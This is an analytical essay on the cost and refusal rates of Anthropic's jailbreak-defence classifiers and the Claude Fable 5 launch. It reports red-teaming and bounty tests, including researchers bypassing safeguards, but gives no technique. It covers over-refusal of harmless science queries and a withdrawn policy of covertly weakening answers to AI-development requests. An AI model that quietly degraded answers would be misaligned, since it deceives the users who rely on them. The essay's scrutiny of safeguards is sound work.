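The compute saving can be smaller in use than in laboratory tests. On their test exchanges, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe followed by a Haiku 4.5 classifier could be more robust than the classifier alone while using 100 times less compute. Saving that much means escalating only about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. At the 5.5% escalation rate seen on real traffic, the saving is about 18-fold.

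The escalation rate will differ between products. A chemistry assistant should have a far higher rate than a travel planner, because more of its ordinary traffic resembles what the probe is meant to detect. A developer can lower the rate by raising the probe's threshold, but then some attacks that the second classifier would have caught never reach it.

The formula applies when escalated exchanges are as long as the rest, but they may be longer, because a long conversation gives the probe more tokens that could trigger escalation. If they were twice as long as average, the second stage would use about twice as much compute. The second classifier also has to read each escalated conversation from the beginning. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that this delays the reply, though only for the small fraction of requests that are escalated.

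Broader rules also raise the share of exchanges escalated to the second stage, because the system can't stop an exchange that the second stage hasn't read. The share escalated is therefore at least as large as the share stopped. This hardly matters at a flag rate of 0.05%, but it could matter for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* (2026) describes the same two stages in that model's cybersecurity safeguards, a check of internal activations followed by a classifier. If a similar cascade handles biology, and 10% of a customer's requests concern biology (an invented figure), the second classifier has to read nearly all of those requests, plus any others the probe escalates. Based on the table, the overhead would then be 1.5% or more for a guarded model priced like Claude 3.5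 Sonnet, and proportionally less for a more expensive one such as Fable 5.

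## How refusals on production traffic were counted

Anthropic also gives headline figures for how often its classifiers refuse requests, with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for its 2025 system and a rate of 0.05% for its 2026 system. The body of the 2025 paper gives two much higher figures, about 44% and about 1.74%, for other versions of the same safeguard. All four come from real traffic, but the classifiers had different tasks and settings, and the researchers did not always count the same thing.

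### Three versions of the 2025 system

| Version | Content it was meant to block | How attacks were tested | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | More than 3,000 hours of attacks by people | About 44% |
| Improved version | The same | Replay of a sample of those attacks | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Machine-generated attacks | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

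For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they report "over 3,000" hours. None of the submitted jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

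The 2025 paper's best evidence of robustness comes from a system that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that strict obstructs attackers even when their questions look innocent. The refusal rate also weakens the study's filter for active participants. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. The prototype would block six or seven of 15 typical Claude.ai requests on average, so the filter can't have done much to separate determined attackers from people who were only trying the system out.

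The improved version had the same scope as the prototype but used the smaller Haiku classifiers, and its refusal rate was about a twenty-fifth of the prototype's. No one attacked it directly. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts that people had written against the prototype on the improved version, and found that fewer succeeded. They warn that this may not be fully representative. The test may overstate the newer system's robustness, because the prompts that did best against the prototype exploited its particular weaknesses. A retrained classifier will have somewhat different weaknesses, and no one looks for them when old prompts are replayed.

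The 0.38-point increase in refusals is for the chemical-weapons version. Sharma and colleagues trained it on a narrower set of rules and did not train it to catch anything outside that subject, such as plans for a bank robbery. They tested it with automated attacks, which Anthropic says consisted of 10,000 machine-generated prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the guarded model.

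In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which people tried to jailbreak a chemical-weapons version of the safeguard. The company counted 339 serious participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the demonstration system, so its settings may have differed from those of the version that raised refusals by 0.38 points. The demonstration is still the closest thing to a human test of that version, and the safeguard did worse in it than the prototype did in its own test.

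The 2025 abstract attributes the 3,000 hours to an "early" system and the 0.38% to "enhanced" classifiers. No version in the paper had both results, but a reader in a hurry can easily conclude that a single safeguard withstood thousands of hours of attack and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

### Nineteen conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, sampled at random from the Claude.ai traffic of Free and Pro users. The sample excludes companies that use the model through the API. The increase amounts to 19 more refusals.

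Anthropic reports that this increase was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced an increase that large. Whether it was significant depends on how the two refusal rates are compared.

One way is to treat them as if they came from two separate groups of 5,000 conversations. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the refusal rate without classifiers, *p*<sub>2</sub> the rate with them and *n* the size of each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is:

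(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) ± 1.96 × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*]

The result depends on the refusal rate without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues show that rate as a bar on a chart whose scale stops at 3%, so the rates in the first column below are assumptions.

| Refusal rate without classifiers (assumed) | Rate with classifiers | 95% interval for the increase, in points |
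|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.88% | 0.06 to 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.38% | −0.05 to 0.81 |
| 2% | 2.38% | −0.19 to 0.95 |

The increase is not significant if its interval includes zero, which happens under this method whenever the unguarded model refuses more than about 0.76% of conversations. If it refuses 2%, the test would need about 23,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 0.38 percentage points. The sample of 5,000 was too small for this comparison, and it also can't rule out an increase of nearly one percentage point.

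### Why pairing matters

Sharma and colleagues describe taking both refusal rates, with and without classifiers, from the same sample of 5,000 conversations. This allows a paired comparison, in which each conversation is compared with itself.

Suppose the unguarded model refuses requests in 100 of the 5,000 conversations. If two separate groups of conversations were compared, one might by chance contain 90 requests that the model refuses without the classifiers, and the other 110. The difference between two such groups has a standard deviation of about 15 conversations, so a gap of 19 could easily arise by chance. If the same conversations and replies are used both times, the same 100 refusals appear in both counts, and the 19 extra ones can only have come from the classifiers.

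The only remaining uncertainty is how many extra refusals another 5,000 conversations would have produced. For a count of 19, the 95% interval is about 11 to 30, or 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, which is well above zero.

Anthropic appears to have used the unpaired method, because it describes calculating its error bars from the standard error of each proportion separately. In a related test on chemistry questions, however, Sharma and colleagues collected the model's replies once, ran the classifiers on those prompts and replies, and counted the blocks that added to the model's own refusals. If they did the same with the Claude.ai conversations, the increase in refusals was statistically significant, and Anthropic understated the evidence for it.

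The researchers may instead have generated new replies for the guarded system. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a few conversations would then have switched between an answer and a refusal for reasons unrelated to the classifiers. But the 19 extra refusals would be statistically insignificant in a paired test only if at least 95 conversations had changed, for example 57 from answer to refusal and 38 the other way.

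This also affects the comparison with 2026, because Anthropic uses the 0.38 figure as the baseline for its claim that refusals fell by 87%. If the 2025 increase could not be distinguished from zero, there was no established increase for the new system to reduce. The paired interval gives the claim a firmer basis, and the drop to 0.05% would be between 78% and 92%, accounting only for sampling error.

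### Limits chosen in advance

The 0.38 also depends on limits that the researchers set before they measured it. The 2025 system stopped an exchange if either of its classifiers fired, and each classifier had its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and picked the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the system could refuse at most 0.5% more than the unguarded model.
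- On WildChat conversations with a single turn, its false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, it could refuse at most 5% more than the unguarded model.

A search like this uses as many of the permitted refusals as help it catch attacks, so its result tends to be close to whichever limit it reaches first. The 0.38 points on Claude.ai are a little below the limit of 0.5 for conversations with several turns, which Claude.ai traffic probably resembles because its average input is very long. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38 on fresh traffic, so it is a real result. But if they had allowed 0.1% or 2% instead, they would presumably have reported a different figure, along with a different success rate for attacks.

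The published limit for single questions was ten times looser and would have allowed an increase much higher than 0.38 points. A company whose users mostly ask one question and leave therefore can't assume that its own increase would be near that figure.

When classifiers are compared at a fixed false-positive rate, an improvement that might otherwise reduce refusals of harmless requests appears as better protection against attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the artificial harmless examples generated from their rules. At the same false-positive rate, including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. A developer can use the same improvement to refuse fewer harmless requests, catch more attacks, or do some of each.

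Better classifiers must account for part of the fall from 44% to 1.74%, since the replayed attacks did not become more successful, but some of it may reflect a decision to be less strict. Between the two versions of the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues expanded the rules on harmless content, trained on more varied examples and recalibrated the thresholds. They don't report how much each change contributed.

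*0%, 45%, or 99%* gives an extreme example of how a low refusal rate can mislead on its own. It tested two text-only classifiers on 300 inputs presented as images, of which 100 were harmful, 100 were harmless but difficult, and 100 were ordinary. The classifiers blocked none of them because the images never reached them. Their false-positive rate of zero would still look excellent in a table of costs. When the same kinds of content were presented as text, the classifiers' block rates were 87 and 80 percentage points higher for harmful inputs than for ordinary ones. The gap between the block rates for harmful and ordinary inputs is more informative than either rate alone.

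In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin depends on how much harm the company thinks a missed request could do, so a more capable model can have a higher refusal rate even if its classifiers are just as accurate.

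A developer can move the threshold, which sets the confidence level the classifier must reach. A developer can also redraw the line between forbidden and permitted content and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. Refusal rates recorded under different rules measure different things.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Several things changed between the two figures that Anthropic compares. Some would push the 2026 figure up and others would push it down.

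| | 2025 figure (0.38) | 2026 figure (0.05%) | Likely effect on the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Refusals added by the classifiers | Everything the classifiers flag | Higher |
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Higher |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries | Probably lower |
| Setting on WildChat | Up to 0.5% extra refusals in longer conversations | 0.1% refusals in the related tests | Lower |
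| Traffic | Claude.ai, Free and Pro users | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Unknown |

The first two rows favour the new system. The 0.05% counts every flagged request, including any that the guarded model would have declined anyway, so the rate of added refusals can be no higher than that. The new system's broader remit also counts in its favour. Among the 2025 systems, the improved version that covered all four kinds of weapon refused 1.74% of traffic. A rate of 0.05% is 97% lower, although it isn't clear whether the 1.74% includes the model's own refusals.

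Counting refusals per query instead of per conversation can lower the reported rate even if the classifier hasn't improved. Suppose that an average conversation contains five queries, and that each flagged conversation contains one flagged query (both numbers are invented). A classifier that stops 0.38% of conversations then stops 0.076% of queries. The actual reduction could be smaller, because these classifiers read the whole conversation so far, and a user who continues after a flag may trigger them again with the next message.

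Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison in their own 2026 paper, where they give refusal rates for four systems on production traffic.

| System | Share of queries refused | Refused per million queries | Change from the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 730 | |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 | −48% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 | −51% |
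| Production version | 0.050% | 500 | −32% |

By this comparison, the production version refuses about a third less than the previous generation, rather than 87% less. The drop from 0.38 to 0.05 is 0.33 points, and about 0.31 of that is the difference between the figure published in 2025 and the rate that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the old design. Exchange classifiers and probes can't explain that difference, because the old design has neither.

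A stricter limit on refusals is one likely explanation for the fall in the refusal rate on production traffic from 0.38% to 0.073%. Cunningham and colleagues set the previous-generation system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a fifth of the increase that the 2025 limit allowed for longer conversations. The production rate also fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, but this may be a coincidence, because the remit and the unit counted changed at the same time and the classifiers were new. The input classifier was still based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a smaller internal model now checked the replies.

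The refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.038% when a single exchange classifier replaced the previous generation's two classifiers. This may be a real gain in accuracy, since a classifier that processes the question along with the answer can more easily identify an odd-looking answer as harmless. The drop may also come from how the researchers set the thresholds. If they set each of the two earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the pair could have refused almost twice as much as one classifier with the same setting, which would match the drop because 0.073 is almost twice 0.038. If they set the combined system to 0.1%, this explanation fails.

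The cascade's slightly lower rate is expected given its structure. The researchers set its second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and a cascade cannot refuse more than its second stage would by itself.

The refusal rates also come from different traffic. In the attack tests, the previous generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the refusal rates come from the same pairings of safeguard and model, they reflect different groups of users at different times. Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the guarded model hardly affects their robustness comparison, but that argument doesn't apply to refusals, which depend on what people ask. If Opus 4 had more programmers and fewer biology students among its users, its classifiers would have flagged less traffic without being any better.

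The exchange classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations but only 0.038% of production queries. WildChat users, who had free access to a public research chatbot, may test its limits more often than paying customers do. The different units, conversations and queries, could also explain part of the gap.

### Tested and costed on the same system

The 2026 paper fixes the mismatch in the 2025 paper. Its 0.05% flag rate, compute use and red-teaming results all come from the same production version, so a buyer can read them together.

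The two-stage cascade refused 0.036% of queries, about 140 fewer per million than the production version. Participants in the bounty programme found no method that got fully detailed answers from the cascade to every test question, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version flags about 39% more queries than the cascade and had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the usual trade-off between fewer refusals and robustness, but the evidence is weak because the production version's vulnerability rate rests on a single successful attack and its design also changed.

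Even the production version's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, so no user experienced the refusals it counts. (A note in the 2026 paper describes all four refusal rates as measurements from the first week after deployment, which doesn't quite fit a month of shadow running.) Shadow running is a good way to measure how often a classifier flags real requests without annoying anyone, but the rate could change once the system starts blocking requests. A person whose harmless question is refused will often rephrase it and try again, which adds queries and perhaps flags. In a shadow deployment, the same person gets an answer and continues the conversation, and the later messages may be flagged instead. Someone with bad intentions also behaves differently when blocked.

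Random error is a much smaller concern than it was in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues don't state how many queries the month contained, but if there were a million, a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 flags, with a 95% interval of about 0.046% to 0.054%. A sample of 5,000 would have been too small to estimate this rate, since it would have contained only two or three flags. It is still uncertain what the flagged queries were.

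### How many of the flags were mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused, and they label a chart of the same rates "False Positive Rate". In its summary, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The company would need to know which queries were harmless to say this, and neither the paper nor the summary describes any check of the flagged ones.

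The flag rate and the false-positive rate can be close to each other and still lead to different conclusions. Suppose that 10 queries in every million are harmful. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system flags 500. Even if it catches all 10 harmful queries, the other 490 flags are mistakes, so at least 98% of the flags are wrong. The false-positive rate is 490 out of 999,990 harmless queries, or 0.049%. In this case, the number in Anthropic's description is almost exactly right, but readers can't tell from it that nearly all the flagged queries are harmless.

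The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of harmful queries, always with 500 flags per million. The true shares are unknown.

| Harmful queries per million (assumed) | Correct flags, at most | Wrong flags, at least | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.050% |
| 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.049% |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 0.040% |
| 500 | 500 | 0% | 0% |

The flag rate is a practical upper limit on the false-positive rate, whatever the share of harmful queries. It sets no useful limit on precision, the share of flags that are correct, which could be anywhere from zero to 100% in the last row and can't exceed 0.2% in the first.

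The ambiguity hardly matters for the 2025 figures. With 10 harmful requests per million, a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.05 harmful conversations on average, so all 19 extra refusals were probably mistakes. Almost all of the prototype's 44% must have been mistakes too. As the flag rate falls, genuine catches can make up a larger share of it, so it becomes less safe to treat the flag rate as the false-positive rate.

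Precision matters most when a flag does more than end a reply. A wrong flag that only ends a reply wastes some of the user's time. If a developer also uses flags to decide which accounts to investigate or suspend, a precision of 2% would mean 49 innocent cases for every guilty one. A flag rate of 0.05% does not show whether this is happening.

It is also not always clear which refusals count as mistakes. The published instructions for Sharma and colleagues' 2025 input classifier require it to flag any conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. If a user taught the model a secret alphabet invented for a children's party, the flag would be correct under these instructions but a false positive by any ordinary standard. The same is true of requests that the developer expects to be harmless but blocks as a deliberate safety margin. Classification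 is also difficult when a toxicology student asks a question that the rules forbid, because the content is dangerous but the student is not.

A developer could settle much of this at little expense by having reviewers judge 400 randomly sampled flagged queries twice each, once against the classifier's rules and once for any sign of harmful intent. This would estimate both kinds of precision to within five percentage points. At 500 flags per million queries, a large service would quickly collect enough flags for the sample.

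The review would still give only an average for the whole service. The chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025 blocked a far larger share of chemistry questions than of Claude.ai traffic in general, so people who work in the fields the classifiers cover can be refused often even when the overall rate is a few hundred flags per million queries.

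## Where false positives fall: technical fields and the 2026 release of Claude Fable 5

Suppose virologists send 1% of a service's queries. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's 2026 system, the classifiers would flag 500 of every million queries. If all 500 came from the virologists, who send 10,000 of the million, the classifiers would stop 5% of their queries. A virologist who sends 20 queries a day would lose one a day on average, and about one day in three would pass without a flag.

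In practice, some flags will fall on other people too. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *e*

Here *s* is the field's share of all queries, *f* is the flag rate within the field, and *e* is the flag rate everywhere else. With a field that sends 1% of queries and an overall rate of 0.05%, the possibilities include:

| Share of all flags that fall on the field | Flag rate in the field | Flag rate for everyone else |
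|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The average is the same in every row, so a virologist can't learn from it what to expect.

### Chemistry questions and the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers had raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. The team separately tested these classifiers on chemistry questions from three collections. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

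| Chemistry questions | Share the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.50% |
| GPQA | 26.05% |
| 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself |

The classifiers were about 17 times as likely to block a GPQA question as an MMLU question. Advanced questions probably look more like the forbidden content because they cover the details of reactions, not just general principles. Working chemists' requests differ from exam questions, though, so the 26% block rate may well overstate how often the classifiers would block them.

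The WildChat queries are closer to ordinary use. The classifiers blocked 34 of them, or 3.4% (95% interval about 2.4% to 4.7%). That is nine times the increase in refusals on Claude.ai, and it would nearly double the refusals people see when asking about chemistry, from 36 to 70 per thousand.

The weighted average also suggests that chemistry doesn't account for most of the 0.38 points. If chemistry makes up 1% of Claude.ai traffic (an assumption) and the classifiers block 3.4% of it, chemistry contributes 0.034 points, or 9% of the total. To account for all of it, chemistry would have to make up 11% of traffic. This is only a rough check because the two sets of users differ, but it suggests that chemists had the highest refusal rate while most of the refused requests came from other people. The rule against teaching the model a cipher may have caused some of those refusals.

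Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers make fewer errors. When a developer uses a small one to save compute, some of the extra errors affect users whose work resembles the forbidden content. The probe in the 2026 system, which flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku classifier did, is an extreme case. Its flags normally lead only to a second check, but its score also counts towards the final decision, so some of its bias against scientific requests may carry over into refusals.

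### Why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad classifiers

The 2025 classifiers blocked harmless chemistry questions by mistake. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic blocked harmless biology questions knowingly.

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, but it has additional classifiers. These cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and the development of the most advanced language models. Anthropic's earlier classifiers targeted a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. The new ones sent most requests about biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

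Anthropic explains in its launch announcement that it was no longer sure a narrow block was enough, because the model had become better at real scientific work and the company worried that well-resourced groups might use it for very risky biological research. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus, of a type used to deliver genes in gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

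Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also reports a design exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. On three teams the biologist was an expert in plant disease, and on the other three a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the expert teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few to measure an effect precisely, but the exercise was Anthropic's strongest sign that the model might replace scarce expertise. The company concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

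In biology, too, harmful and useful requests can look the same. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as this kind of research. Anthropic expected a broad classifier to frustrate biologists but chose one anyway, because waiting for a more precise version would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

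The classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which also helps against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks only slightly extend what a user can get from the model. If the margin is wide, a user who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

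This is a reasonable argument for a wide margin, but the margin mostly affects people whose work lies close to the boundary. These people would also benefit most from a model with strong scientific and security skills.

### The complaints

Users began complaining within a day of the release. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, had found that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguard. Another user complained that Fable 5 would not help edit an application security architect's résumé, and another asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software. Silicon Canals reported that, in tests by two news outlets, Fable 5 handed questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions to the older model. Understanding AI cited "What is protein?" as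 an example of the filters' strictness and judged them almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, was switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". According to his explanation, summarised in Hyrax (2026), Claude Code sends the model a long preamble with every request, which includes the names of any outside data sources the user has connected. One of Famulare's had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, and he concluded that the classifier was reacting to such terms.

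Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. Any of these can therefore trigger a false positive, even when the user's question would not. An epidemiologist who has connected a data source that triggers the checks could lose access to Fable 5 in nearly every session, while a novelist might never lose it.

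AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic told Claburn that it had made the safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives in biology.

### What the published percentages refer to

Reports of how much Fable 5's safeguards affected range from 0.05% of queries to about 5% of sessions, but the two figures describe different systems.

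Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, six months before Fable 5 came out. The rate covers only the narrower weapons classifiers and does not measure how often Fable 5 switched models.

The 5% figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, which says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. It covers visible fallbacks on all topics, whether or not the flag was correct, so it is neither a false-positive rate nor a rate for biology alone. Anthropic published it at launch and attributed it to "early data", so it presumably reflects testing and early customers, not later traffic. The announcement also says that more than 95% of sessions have no fallback. Silicon Canals confused the two statements and quoted Anthropic as saying that the safeguards triggered in more than 95% of sessions.

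In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that a separate, hidden safeguard against helping with AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic replaced two days after launch with a description that gives no percentage.

| Figure | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | All flags by the weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Queries |
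| Less than 5% | Visible fallbacks from Fable 5 at launch, on all topics | Sessions |
| About 0.03% | Requests affected by Fable 5's original hidden safeguard | Traffic |

Like a rate per conversation, a rate per session is normally higher than a rate per query. If every query has the same chance *p* of triggering a fallback, and a session has *k* queries, the share of sessions with at least one fallback is:

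1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For a session rate of 5%, the query rate *p* would be 0.51% with 10 queries per session and 0.05% with 100. Sessions of 100 requests are plausible in programming, where the model may call itself repeatedly to finish one task. But the assumption that every query is equally likely to be flagged fits Fable 5 poorly. Famulare's flags came from material present in every request, and a session about gardening would have almost no chance of a flag however long it lasted. The session rate can't be converted into a query rate without data on who triggered the fallbacks.

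The session rate doesn't show how many people were affected. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, about 64% of people with 20 sessions a month would see at least one. If the fallbacks were instead concentrated among 5% of these people, that group would see one in every session and the rest would see none.

### Falling back instead of refusing

Anthropic's main argument for fallback is that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5. The difference varies by task, and benchmarks give some idea of its size.

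*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, includes results that count the safeguards' refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The drop means the safeguards blocked at least 37% of the questions. GPQA also includes physics, which the safeguards don't target, so the rate for biology and chemistry must have been higher. The model's overall score, which covers many subjects, fell only to 74.92%, so this average also hides most of the drop in the affected fields.

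The same article reports a test in which Opus 4.8 did answer the diverted requests. The test was Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it finished itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

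If Fable 5 would have passed the diverted tasks at its usual rate, the result without safeguards would have been 22.8%. With refusals instead of fallback, it would have been about 19.3%. Fallback therefore reduced the loss from 3.5 points to 0.8, or by more than three quarters. This estimate is approximate because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others.

Frequent fallbacks don't always make results much worse. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still came only slightly behind Mythos 5 on almost all the coding tests, because Opus 4.8 could usually finish this kind of work. Opus 4.8 is less likely to help a biologist who wanted Fable 5 for something Opus 4.8 couldn't do, and Anthropic chose it as the fallback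 because it is less capable in the restricted fields.

A single fallback can also affect later answers, because the conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. If the user switches back without editing the flagged message, the classifiers may flag it again. A count of flagged queries leaves out the later questions that the weaker model answers.

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to a fallback is automatic and the user sees a notice. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained to developers on launch day, in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that companies using the model through the API get a blocked request and a stated reason unless they set up a fallback themselves. For a company that hasn't done this, the launch figure of less than 5% would refer to refusals.

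Under Anthropic's billing rules, a biologist with a harmless question may pay a small amount for a classifier's mistaken block. By autumn 2026, the company charged for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers blocked before the model wrote anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It did not charge for requests that its other classifiers blocked at that point. At $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request as long as the average Claude.ai input in the 2025 paper would cost about 19 cents. Customers pay separately for the Opus answer, with a credit for text that Opus has to process again.

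### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were visible from the start, but Anthropic wrote in the original system card that users would not see when it limited the model's effectiveness on AI development requests, such as building the infrastructure to train frontier models. Users would still get an answer from Fable 5, but the system would deliberately weaken it. The system could do this by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or using a slightly retrained version of the model.

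Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to break that rule would gain the most.

The company estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate within those organisations would therefore be high. If they sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, it would have affected about 3%.

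The reaction was much angrier than the one to the biology classifier. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

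Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that making a visible safeguard robust to people probing its limits takes time, whereas a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and have very few false positives. Anthropic apologised and said it now considered hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests did. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

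By Anthropic's account, it had kept false positives low partly by hiding the safeguard. Critics could reply that hiding a false positive also makes it more harmful, because a researcher who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, while one who gets a weakened answer may trust it or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. The affected sessions involved no fallback, so they would not have shown up in the published fallback rate. They would have counted among the more than 95% of sessions in which Anthropic described Fable 5's performance as effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

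The change made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the notice and wrote that it would be much better if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals entirely.

### A stricter cybersecurity classifier in July

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

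Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In its view, the Amazon researchers had reached only the safety margin. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company warned that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It published no figure for that increase, although Fable 5 probably had more programmers than biologists among its users.

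In July, Anthropic also published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

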